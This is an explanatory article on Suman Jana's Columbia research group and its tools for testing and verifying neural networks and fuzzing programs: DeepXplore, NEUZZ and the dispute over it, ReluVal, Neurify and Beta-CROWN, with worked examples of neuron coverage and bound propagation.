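# Suman Jana's research group at Columbia: how its work on testing and verifying machine learning spread

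## Who was in the group and what they wanted to check

Suman Jana is a computer scientist at Columbia University. His research group searches for failures in neural networks, the trained models behind image recognition, driving software and much malware detection. It also tries to prove that particular failures cannot happen, and uses neural networks to find bugs in ordinary programs. Kexin Pei, Shiqi Wang, Dongdong She, Mathias Lécuyer and Yizheng Chen worked with Jana on much of this research.

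Jana earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2014 and spent the following year as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, according to Columbia Engineering's profile *Suman Jana*. He joined Columbia in January 2016 and is now an associate professor. On his homepage, Jana gives his goal as "a unified science of trustworthy computation" for reasoning about programs, neural networks and AI agents "with the same mathematics". This is difficult because programs are discrete (a program either takes a branch or it doesn't), while the mathematics of machine learning is continuous. Jana describes two approaches to the problem. His group treats neural networks as programs to test and verify, from the testing tool DeepXplore to the verifier α,β-CROWN. It also makes programs smooth enough for the optimization methods of machine learning, beginning with the bug-finding tool NEUZZ.

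That wording is recent and comes from a page that lists papers up to 2026. An older Columbia University profile, from when Jana was an assistant professor, describes a narrower concern, that machine-learning systems make dangerous mistakes on "rare corner case inputs", meaning unusual combinations of conditions. Its example is a fatal crash in which a Tesla failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Most of the five researchers' work with Jana addresses this narrower concern. The interest in language models shows in his teaching. His course on machine-learning security, *COMS 4995* (Jana, 2026), covers prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into the text a model reads), data poisoning and the theft of models.

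### The five researchers

| Researcher | Relation to Jana | Dates | Best-known work with Jana | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kexin Pei | Doctoral student of Jana and Junfeng Yang | Papers with Jana, 2017–2024 | DeepXplore | Assistant professor, University of Chicago, since 2024 |
| Shiqi Wang | Doctoral student of Jana | PhD 2022 | ReluVal and α,β-CROWN | Probably Meta |
| Dongdong She | Doctoral student working with Jana and Baishakhi Ray | Papers with Jana, 2019–2024 | NEUZZ | Assistant professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
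| Yizheng Chen | Postdoc at Columbia, also at Berkeley | PhD 2017 (Georgia Tech); papers with Jana, 2019–2021 | Robust malware classifiers | Assistant professor, University of Maryland, since 2023 |
| Mathias Lécuyer | Co-author | PhD 2019 (Columbia); paper with Jana, 2019 | PixelDP | Assistant professor, University of British Columbia, since 2021 |

"Jana's group" is a loose term for these people. Pei names Jana and Junfeng Yang as his advisers and says he also worked closely with Baishakhi Ray; Yang and Ray were both at Columbia. He took up his post in 2024, according to the University of Chicago's profile *Kexin Pei*. Dongdong She reports doing the doctorate with Jana and Ray, and now studies the security of language models and their use in finding and exploiting software flaws. Chen already had a doctorate when she came to Columbia, according to the University of Maryland's profile *Yizheng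 Chen*. Her best-known paper with Jana is *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), which they wrote with Wang and Dongdong She.

Lécuyer lists Roxana Geambasu, Augustin Chaintreau and Daniel Hsu, not Jana, as his doctoral supervisors at Columbia. Geambasu and Hsu also co-wrote the PixelDP paper, with Jana and Vaggelis Atlidakis. After a postdoc at Microsoft Research, Lécuyer moved to Vancouver in the summer of 2021 to join the UBC Department of Computer Science, according to its announcement *Privacy and security researcher Dr. Mathias Lécuyer new to UBC* (2021). The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's profile *Mathias Lécuyer* also lists him as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and head of research at the company Wiremind.

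Wang probably now works at Meta rather than Amazon, but the evidence is not conclusive. His old homepage, which he has marked as out of date, names Jana as his adviser and Amazon as his employer. His GitHub profile, tcwangshiqi-columbia, also gives Amazon and dates his doctorate to 2022. More recently, *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a Shiqi Wang at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The name is common, so this may be a different person. But the paper is about training language models to write code, which fits Wang's earlier work leading robustness research on Amazon's code-writing model CodeWhisperer.

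Pei co-authored both NEUZZ and ReluVal, so the students' projects overlapped a good deal. α,β-CROWN came from a team mostly outside Columbia. The award certificate from the 2021 VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural network verifiers, lists nine people at four universities, and only Wang and Jana were at Columbia.

### Networks, programs and ways of checking them

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. The most common rule in the group's work is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer might produce a score for each possible label,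 and the label with the highest score is the answer. Developers set the weights by training the network, which means adjusting them little by little until the network's answers match a large set of examples.

Each ReLU has two modes, off and on. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to analyse. But a network with 1,000 ReLUs could have up to 2^1000 combinations of modes, far too many to examine one at a time.

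The gradient is a list of numbers that measure how much a small change in each part of the input changes the output. If the gradient for one pixel is 0.01, raising that pixel's brightness by one unit raises the output by about 0.01. Training uses a similar list for the weights. A tester can use gradients to search deliberately for a troublesome input, because they show which changes will raise or lower the output.

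Gradients also help explain why networks are fragile. An image might have 150,000 input values, each with a gradient of size 0.01. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the correct label's score reduces that score by only 0.0001 per value, but by about 15 in total if the gradients hold steady over such a small step. That may be more than enough to change the network's answer. If it does, the altered image is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong.

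Ordinary programs lack this kind of guidance. A program that crashes only when a certain field equals 4,711 behaves identically at 4,710 and at 12, so nearby inputs don't reveal that the crash is close. Testers usually use fuzzing, which runs the program on many automatically generated inputs to find crashes and reach new code. NEUZZ trains a neural network to imitate the program and uses the network's gradients to guide that search.

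Testing means searching for inputs on which a system fails. It can show that a system fails, but it can't rule out failures on inputs that weren't tried. Verification means trying to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a given set, for example that a model gives a road sign the same label under every brightness change of up to ten levels.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Suppose the correct label's smallest actual lead over its nearest rival, anywhere in the set, is 0.4. A sound verifier may compute a cautious lower limit of 0.1, which proves the property because the lead never reaches zero. It may instead compute a limit of −0.2, which is still valid but leaves open whether the rival overtakes or the limit is just too low. A verifier that stops there is sound but incomplete. In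 the conference talk *Efficient Neural Network Verification using Branch and Bound*, Jana describes settling such cases by splitting the problem into easier pieces and applying a fast, sound but incomplete method to each.

### Why the usual measures of quality fall short

The group set out its reasons for building such tools in an overview article, *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*. The article describes DeepXplore and DeepTest, which test networks, and VeriVis, ReluVal and Neurify, which verify them. Its nine authors include Pei, Wang, Jana, Yang and Ray.

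They first challenge the standard way of validating a network, which is to measure its accuracy on a randomly selected test set. Such a set contains few or no corner cases. Suppose a car's vision network fails under a combination of glare and angle that occurs once in 100,000 images. A random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no such image. If it contains one, measured accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody will notice. But a fleet of cars that processes a million images a day will encounter the failure about ten times daily.

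Collecting more data helps only slowly, because the space of possible inputs is enormous and people have to label what they gather. In the view of Pei and colleagues, research on adversarial examples doesn't solve this problem either, because attack methods search for the easiest failure and then stop. These methods also mostly add faint noise, whereas a car is more likely to meet fog or a low sun.

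Software engineers have long faced the same question of how much testing is enough, and their most common measure is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Low coverage is a useful warning, because tests can't catch a bug in error-handling code they never run. But the measure is meaningless for a neural network, because its decisions depend on its weights rather than on branches in the code. Every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so any single image gives 100% coverage. DeepXplore instead used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold.

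### Transformation-invariant properties

Any check also needs a standard of right and wrong. A sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in order. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a driving network. Pei and colleagues compare writing one to recreating the logic of a human driver, and they point out that many slightly different steering angles are equally safe on the same stretch of road.

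So the group used a much weaker requirement: if a transformation T ought not to matter, such as a small rotation or a change of light, the network's answer on T(x) should match its answer on the original input x. For labels, that normally means the same label. For a number such as a steering angle, it means a difference below some threshold. This lets a tester check that a network still detects a pedestrian when the picture gets a little brighter, without having to define what a pedestrian looks like.

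These checks cover only part of correct behavior. A network that labeled every image "stop sign" would pass every such check, so accuracy has to be measured too. The size of the transformation also matters, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. VeriVis addresses both problems by limiting the transformation (to rotations within five degrees, for example) and requiring the label to be correct.

Thresholds for numerical answers take some judgement. If θ̂ is the steering angle a human assigned to an image and θₜ is the network's prediction after the transformation, DeepTest accepts the prediction when

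(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images. A small λ flags harmless wobbles as errors, while a large one lets real errors through. The rule has an awkward side effect: a network that steers badly to begin with has a larger MSE, and so gets more room to go wrong.

Together, the tools cover seven kinds of transformation: blurring, contrast, brightness, occlusion by another object, geometric changes such as rotation and shear, weather, and small, bounded changes made independently to every input value. Some are cruder than they sound, such as weather, which means laying a picture of rain or fog over the original. No single tool handles all seven, and ReluVal handles only the bounded changes.

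How hard a property is to verify depends heavily on the kind of change made to the image. An angle of rotation can be any real number, but pixels have whole-number positions and brightness values, so many angles give exactly the same picture. The VeriVis team showed that at most n³ angles cover every possible rotation of an image with n pixels. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, that is at most about 480 million pictures, which a computer can check. If each pixel of the same digit can shift independently by one brightness level, the article puts the count at 2^784, a number with 237 digits. That is too many images to check one by one, so ReluVal and Neurify analyze whole ranges of inputs at once.

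The same idea applies to malware detection. A detector should still flag a malicious PDF file after its author changes details that have nothing to do with the attack. In one case, a detector passed a malicious file as benign after its size attribute was raised from 1 to 34, its number of actions from 0 to 21 and its font objects from 1 to 20. Pei and colleagues report thousands of such errors across image classifiers, driving models, commercial vision services and malware detectors. The driving models included entries in a public challenge run by the online school Udacity, so those results provide little evidence about cars on sale. The tools proved at most 32% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, safe from the transformations tried.

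Even a successful proof has a narrow reach because, as the article states, the tools check properties "on the individual, not all possible, inputs". A proof that one photograph of a stop sign keeps its label under every small rotation applies only to that photograph. The researchers hope that guarantees on a representative sample will carry over to new inputs from the same source, just as machine learning assumes that what a model learns will. That is a reasonable hope, but it brings back part of the original problem. If glare at a certain angle is missing from the sample, and no transformation on the list produces it, the verifier will never check it.

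The caveat matters less for systems with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses a manoeuvre from inputs such as the intruder's distance, speed and angle of approach. ReluVal can prove that a property of this system holds across a whole range of inputs, such as every intruder speed from 0 to 500 miles per hour, without starting from a particular encounter.

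At the time of the article, the tools also couldn't handle batch normalization, a common step that rescales values inside a network, or activation rules such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU. Every property on the list was one a programmer could write as an operation on pixels or numbers. Pei and colleagues gave the change from summer to winter as an example of something they wanted to check but couldn't.

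## Testing networks and programs with gradients: Kexin Pei and Dongdong She

Kexin Pei was the lead author of *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the testing tool that introduced neuron coverage. It counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input.

Take a network with four neurons. Input A activates neurons 1 and 2, and input B activates neurons 2 and 3. Together they activate three of the four, so coverage is 75%. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all inputs" where it needs "for some input". Read literally, it would give 25% here, and adding tests could never raise the score.)

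### How DeepXplore searches

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job. Suppose three networks all label a photograph "car". DeepXplore picks one of them, network j, and alters the photograph so that j loses confidence in "car" while the other two keep theirs. At the same time it tries to switch on a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It does both by maximizing

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x),

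where Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence that image x belongs to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The two λ values set how much weight each goal gets. Every term has a gradient, so DeepXplore can work out how each pixel affects the total, take a small step in the best direction and repeat until network j gives a different answer from the others.

The user limits what the steps may change. In most of the image experiments, DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole picture. It could add entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists the app's permissions and components, but could not remove any, so that the app would still work.

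DeepXplore detects errors by comparing the outputs of several networks instead of relying on human labels. If two networks classify an image as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong. The method can't tell which one, so Pei and colleagues used the majority's classification as the label for retraining. It also misses any mistake that all the networks share, and it struggles when networks are nearly identical. When two digit classifiers differed by one training image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

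Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, Udacity driving footage, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. One driving network correctly steered left, but steered right into a guard rail when the same scene was slightly darker. The generated tests achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs.

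Those last two figures show only that the optimizer works, since coverage is one of the things it maximizes. A small experiment on handwritten digits is more useful for judging whether coverage is worth maximizing. Pei and colleagues ran it with and without the coverage term. Including the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and cut the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, but it also moved the altered images 7% to 30% further from their starting images. The researchers counted this as greater diversity. It is a weak measure of diversity, because a hundred images that all move a long way in the same direction would score well.

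The PDF results also raise doubts about neuron coverage as a metric. The ordinary test set already activated every neuron in the malware detectors, yet DeepXplore still found at least 789 disagreements for each detector.

### What neuron coverage measures

Critics soon questioned whether coverage helped find the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributed the successes of high-coverage testing mainly to the adversarial search used with it.

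Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger check. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across neurons, which raises coverage. They then generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and compared coverage with three qualities of a good suite. Of 64 results for each quality, very few showed the strong positive correlation one would hope for:

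| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Uses natural-looking inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Spreads its results over different answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first row is less damaging to neuron coverage than it looks, because an attack that must also spread activity across neurons will usually be worse at causing errors. DeepXplore had the same drawback, and Pei and colleagues wanted coverage to increase the variety of errors rather than the number. But the third row measures variety, and the result there is hardly better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), also found that coverage-driven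 testing uncovers fewer defects than methods that only follow gradients towards errors.

Replacing the crude threshold has proved difficult. A 2023 metric called NLC measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show its problem with one neuron. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so a larger test suite gets a lower score. NLC's designers proposed counting a test only when it raises the score, but then the order matters. The final score is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if they run last. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that reordering tests could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The original neuron coverage doesn't have this flaw, because a neuron stays covered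 once it has passed the threshold.

Language models raise further problems because they write text one piece at a time, which the older measures ignore, according to *LeCov* (2024). It proposes counting which neurons are active at a given step and which stay active over many steps. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on models including BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, all small or old by current standards.

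Their main experiment tests whether neuron coverage responds to errors or just to new inputs. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and added slightly altered versions that fooled it. Neuron coverage of Llama-2, at a threshold of 0.75, rose from 37.1% to as much as 41.7%. But coverage also rose when they added similarly altered inputs that the model still classified correctly. Across the experiments, the inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. For BERT at a threshold of 0.25, the unaltered inputs already covered every neuron, so the altered ones could not increase coverage.

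Coverage worked better as a measure of variety, rising with a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with a more even mix of categories in 30 of 33. Using it to guide test generation helped a little. Ren and colleagues report an increase in adversarial examples of 4.56% in their abstract and 3.35% in their introduction. *RACC* (2026) goes further and calls the older measures impractical at the scale of large language models. It proposes measuring coverage along chosen directions in a model's internal representations instead.

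So a low score may still be a useful sign that a test suite is too narrow, but a high score is a very poor guide to how many errors remain.

### NEUZZ: giving a program a slope

DeepXplore exploits gradients that a neural network already has. NEUZZ, whose lead author was Dongdong She, has to create them for an ordinary program.

Imagine a program that takes a certain branch when x is greater than 100. Plot 1 where it takes the branch and 0 where it doesn't. The graph is flat at 0, jumps at 100 and is flat again at 1. At x = 60 the slope is zero, so it gives a fuzzer no hint whether to raise x or lower it. Now fit a smooth curve to the step, such as

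1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 100)/10)).

At x = 60 the curve's height is only 0.018 and its slope about 0.0018, but the slope is positive, so the search should increase x. At x = 90 the slope is about ten times larger. Neural program smoothing uses slopes this way for thousands of branches at once, with a neural network serving as the curve.

She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

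1. AFL, a widely used fuzzer that makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that reach new code, runs for an hour. It collects about 2,000 inputs, and NEUZZ records which edges each one covers. (An edge is a jump from one block of the program to another.)
2. NEUZZ trains a small network to predict the covered edges from the bytes of the input file. It merges edges that always occur together and drops those that no input has reached, which cuts the number of edges to predict from about 65,000 to about 4,000.
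3. For a chosen edge, it computes the gradient of the prediction with respect to every byte, and picks the bytes with the largest gradients.
4. It changes those bytes step by step through their possible values, first in the direction of the gradient and then in the other. It begins with a few bytes and moves on to larger groups.
5. It runs the program on a million of these altered inputs, adds any that reach new edges to the training data, and retrains the network.

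Finding the right bytes matters in the LAVA-M benchmark because its planted bugs are triggered only when the input passes a check for a particular four-byte code. A blind guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. The researchers modified the programs to compare the code one byte at a time, used the gradient to find where it began, and then tried all 256 values for each byte, for at most 1,024 attempts. Some of the improvement came from modifying the check rather than from the gradient.

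On ten real programs, NEUZZ found 60 bugs in 24 hours, compared with 29 for AFL. Dongdong She and colleagues reported that NEUZZ found 31 previously unknown bugs that the rival fuzzers had missed, and reached about three times as many new edges as those fuzzers.

NEUZZ's lead over AFL looks much larger when only new edges are counted. On readelf, a tool that displays the contents of program files, NEUZZ found 4,942 new edges, more than six times AFL's 746. Neither figure includes the 4,490 edges that AFL had already reached in its opening hour. With those added, the totals are 9,432 and 5,236, and the lead is 80%. On the PDF viewer mupdf, a 32% lead in new edges becomes a 2% lead in total coverage. Counting only new edges is still a fair way to compare fuzzers that start from the same inputs.

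The neural network's contribution also varied by program. With the same number of altered inputs, a purely linear model reached 1,723 new edges on readelf, and the network reached 1,800. On libxml, which reads XML files, the linear model reached 117 and the network 256.

### The dispute over NEUZZ

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested six fuzzers on 23 programs, running each fuzzer on each program 30 times for 24 hours. The main comparison took more than 11 years of processor time. They concluded that the original performance claims for NEUZZ and its successors do not hold. AFL reached more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. AFL++, the newer version of AFL, came first on ten, more than any other fuzzer. The researchers also built an improved version of NEUZZ, called NEUZZ++, on top of AFL++. It beat the original NEUZZ on most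 programs but usually lost to unmodified AFL++.

Nicolae and colleagues then looked at what the neural network had learned. Dongdong She and colleagues had reported that their network predicted edges with about 95% accuracy. But most inputs miss most edges, so a network can score well by nearly always predicting "not covered". For pcre2, a library that searches text for patterns, only 4.3% of the entries in the training data were "covered", so always predicting "not covered" would be right 95.7% of the time. The trained network was right 96% of the time and identified 3% of the covered edges. However, Nicolae and colleagues measured this on NEUZZ++, and their training data differed from that of the original experiments.

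Their more fundamental objection is that NEUZZ drops edges that no input has reached, so the network has no output for the edges that would be most useful for a fuzzer to find. In the example above, if every recorded input has x at or below 100, the branch disappears from the training data and there is no gradient to follow toward it. The NEUZZ paper describes targeting "unexplored edges", but in this design those can only be edges that some other input has already reached.

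The fuzzer can still discover new branches. Dongdong She and colleagues give an example in which the fuzzer has already found two branches and an undiscovered one lies between them, so moving from one towards the other passes through it. Nicolae and colleagues regard such finds as mostly luck. Adding missing edges to the data may not be enough to fix the problem. PreFuzz, a successor to NEUZZ, records the neighbours of covered edges, but AFL still beat it on 18 of the 23 programs.

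The NEUZZ team answered in She, Pei and colleagues (2024), *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, a short paper that calls the 2023 conclusion "entirely wrong". Jana is among its authors. They allege four errors:

- A setting that was never switched on left NEUZZ in a slow mode, which starts the program afresh for every input, while its rivals ran in a fast one.
- A mistyped function name crashed NEUZZ's Python component partway through the runs.
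- The training data came from several dissimilar starting files, when NEUZZ needs inputs that are all slight variations on one file.
- NEUZZ saves its results in two folders, and the 2023 study counted only one.

If the crash and the missing folder are as described, the 2023 coverage figures for NEUZZ are too low. The other two points are less decisive. Nicolae and colleagues had also run four programs with every fuzzer in the slow mode, and they still couldn't reproduce NEUZZ's reported advantage over AFL. On training data, the original paper said any existing inputs could potentially serve, provided they showed diverse behaviour. Besides, seven of the 23 programs had only one starting file, and AFL lost on at most three programs overall, so it must have beaten NEUZZ on at least four of those seven. The reply barely addresses the results for NEUZZ++ and doesn't respond to the objection about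 missing edges.

After fixing the errors, She and colleagues reran NEUZZ and AFL on four programs, with five runs each. They call the results preliminary.

| Program | Edges, NEUZZ | Edges, AFL | NEUZZ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| bloaty | 5,626 | 5,092 | 10% |
| curl | 9,086 | 8,878 | 2% |
| freetype | 8,267 | 6,157 | 34% |
| libxml | 8,433 | 6,619 | 27% |

This is reasonable evidence that a properly configured NEUZZ can beat AFL. But the rerun leaves out AFL++, which did best in 2023 and which a practitioner would be more likely to choose. Nicolae and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, and there doesn't seem to have been an independent rerun. The original results are still repeated, for example in the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), which credits NEUZZ with "substantial improvements" over AFL.

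### What Pei and She did next

Pei, who also helped build the verifiers ReluVal and Neurify, turned to models that learn what programs do. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (2024), which he wrote with Jana, Yang and others, starts from the fact that some changes to code don't affect its meaning. If one line sets a to 1 and the next sets b to 2, swapping them changes nothing, but an ordinary language model may give a different answer. Pei and his co-authors addressed this by building the symmetry into the model's attention layers, instead of training it on many reordered copies. The layers use a graph of which statements depend on which, and the model's prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only for reorderings that the graph identifies as harmless.

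Pei also co-wrote SWE-bench (2023) with six others. This benchmark, led from Princeton, tests whether language models can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. It has 2,294 tasks, and a fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. The best model in the original paper solved about 2%. By late 2025, leading models solved around 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by people, so in 2026 it does little to distinguish the strongest systems.

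His recent projects apply language models to the group's older problems. ExVerus (2026) uses counterexamples, concrete cases in which an attempted proof fails, to help a model repair proofs about Rust programs. In Locus (2026), co-written with Yizheng Chen, a language model writes conditions that a program should satisfy on the way to a suspected bug. The fuzzer uses these conditions to check whether it is getting closer, which is the kind of guidance NEUZZ was designed to get from a gradient.

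Dongdong She stayed closer to fuzzing. FOX (2024), written with Jana, treats fuzzing as a control problem in which the fuzzer keeps redirecting its effort as results come in. It uses AFL++ as a baseline. RandSet is also about fuzzing. Empc is about symbolic execution, which works out the conditions an input must meet to follow a given path through a program. The move to language-model security came later, and that work now includes agents.

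## Proving limits on a network's output: Shiqi Wang

DeepXplore and NEUZZ search for failures, while Shiqi Wang's doctoral research with Jana aimed to prove limits on a network's output. Its basic method is bound propagation, in which the verifier takes a whole range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. If a steering angle must stay below 20 and the computed upper limit is 16, the requirement holds for every input in the range. The computed limits are often far too loose, and most of Wang's research went into tightening them.

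### ReluVal: calculating with ranges

ReluVal, the first of these verifiers, appeared in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). It starts from interval arithmetic, which adds and multiplies ranges instead of single numbers.

Suppose one neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum, f(x) = 2x − x. For x in [0, 1], the true range of the output is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the first neuron and [−1, 0] for the second, and adds them to get [−1, 2]. This range is too wide because the method treats the two neurons' inputs as independent, when both are the same x. An output of −1 would need x to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

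ReluVal reduces this overestimate in two ways. It keeps x as a symbol for as long as possible, so that 2x and −x combine into x and the range comes out as exactly [0, 1]. It also splits the input range into pieces. For x in [0, 0.5], plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1], and for x in [0.5, 1] it gives [0, 1.5]. Together they cover [−0.5, 1.5], which is closer to the true range than [−1, 2]. Each further round of halving the pieces halves the remaining excess.

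ReluVal needs both remedies because it can't always keep a neuron's formula after a ReLU. If the neuron's input could be either negative or positive, ReluVal replaces the formula with fixed numbers, and it splits the input range when the result is too loose. It uses gradients to choose which input to split. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each piece to check whether that point is a real violation.

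The main test used the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five inputs and chooses one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Reluplex, an earlier verifier built on a specialized logic solver, ran for more than five days on one property without settling it, while ReluVal proved it in about four hours. In another test, on 40 cases that contained violations, ReluVal found a violation in all 40, while a strong gradient attack started from 50 random points found one in only 24.

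Images were much harder to verify because they have far more inputs. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five inputs once produces 32 pieces, but halving each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit produces 2^784. On a classifier of these images, Wang and colleagues proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when every pixel could change by one brightness level, and 721 when it could change by two. The share fell quickly towards zero with larger changes.

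### Neurify: drawing lines around a ReLU

Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), keeps more information at each ReLU and splits the problem differently.

A ReLU neuron is hard to analyze when its input can be negative or positive, say anywhere from −1 to 2, because the neuron could then be off or on. No single linear formula describes its output over that range, so ReluVal records only that the output lies between 0 and 2.

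Neurify encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines. For z from −1 to 2, the upper line is y = 2(z + 1)/3, which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line is y = 2z/3, which touches it at the bend. For general limits l < 0 < u, the lines are

upper: y = u(z − l)/(u − l)  lower: y = uz/(u − l).

The lines are only 2/3 apart in this example, and both are still formulas in z, so later terms can cancel against them. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(z) − z/2, whose true range is [0, 1]. Neurify's lines give [−1/6, 1], which is much closer to the true range than the [−1, 2.5] given by ReluVal's fixed numbers.

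If the result is still inconclusive, Neurify splits on a neuron instead of an input. It treats z ≤ 0 and z > 0 as separate cases, where z is the input to the neuron's ReLU, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each. It then passes each case to a linear-programming solver, which looks for a violation that meets all the linear conditions. Any violation the solver finds may exist only in the approximation, so Neurify checks it on the real network.

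The times for the ACAS Xu properties show the progress from one tool to the next:

| ACAS Xu property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | Over 123 hours, unfinished | 4.1 hours | 7.6 minutes |
| Property 2 | 34 hours | 33 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Property 6 | 61 hours | 47 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| All fifteen | Over 420 hours | 49 hours | 5.4 hours |

Total running times are more informative than the headline speedups. The ReluVal paper reports a 200-fold speedup over Reluplex, given as an average in one place and a maximum in another, while the individual speedups range from about 1 to more than 24,000 times. By total time, ReluVal was at least 8 times faster. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal on average, but by total time it was about 9 times faster.

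Neurify could also analyze a driving network with more than 10,000 ReLUs and 30,000 inputs, though only within narrow limits. The property to be proved was that the steering angle would change by less than 30 degrees, a generous allowance. When each pixel could change by one level, Neurify proved this for five of ten images and ran out of time on the rest. At two levels, it proved one, found violations in two and left seven undecided after an hour. It proved all ten images safe for brightness changes of up to ten levels, which were easier to analyze because all the pixels change together.

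### Beta-CROWN: putting the splits to use

Splitting on neurons is a form of branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower limit on the output for each piece of the problem, discards the pieces where the limit is above zero, and splits the rest again. Once it has split every uncertain neuron, no approximation remains. But there may be hundreds of thousands of pieces, and linear-programming solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors.

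In 2018, Huan Zhang and four co-authors had introduced CROWN, a faster way to compute the limits. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a straight line, until it has a linear formula in the inputs alone. The minimum of such a formula over a box is easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

However, CROWN can't make full use of the conditions that the splits create. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a neuron that receives x + y, with x and y both between −1 and 1. CROWN limits this sum to [−2, 2]. If an earlier split requires x − y ≥ 0, CROWN can't take that into account. It may even keep splitting a piece that contains no possible inputs.

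Beta-CROWN brings each condition into the bound through a multiplier, β. For a piece defined by z ≥ 0, the simplest form is

minimum of f over the piece ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [minimum of (f − βz) over the whole box].

Inside the piece, z is never negative, so subtracting βz never raises the value, and the result is still a valid lower limit. Outside the piece, z is negative, so subtracting βz raises the value, and those irrelevant points lower the limit less. For a piece defined by z < 0, βz is added instead.

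Suppose the output within one piece is f = x − 2y + 2, and the condition is x − y ≥ 0. With β = 0, the condition has no effect and the minimum over the box is −1, at x = −1 and y = 1. That point isn't in the piece, but the verifier can't prove that f is positive. With β = 1, the expression becomes

(x − 2y + 2) − (x − y) = 2 − y,

whose minimum is 1. That proves the property for this piece.

A real problem has one β for every split. Beta-CROWN improves them all by following gradients on a graphics processor, with many pieces in each batch. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid limit, so stopping early makes the limit looser but never wrong. If no input satisfies a piece's conditions, the limit grows without bound as β increases, so the verifier discards the piece.

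The α in the name of the later tool, α,β-CROWN, is another adjustable number, the slope of the lower line. Neurify fixed this slope, at 2/3 in the example above, but any line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. A paper that Wang and Jana co-wrote before Beta-CROWN had shown how to optimize α. Beta-CROWN optimizes α and β together.

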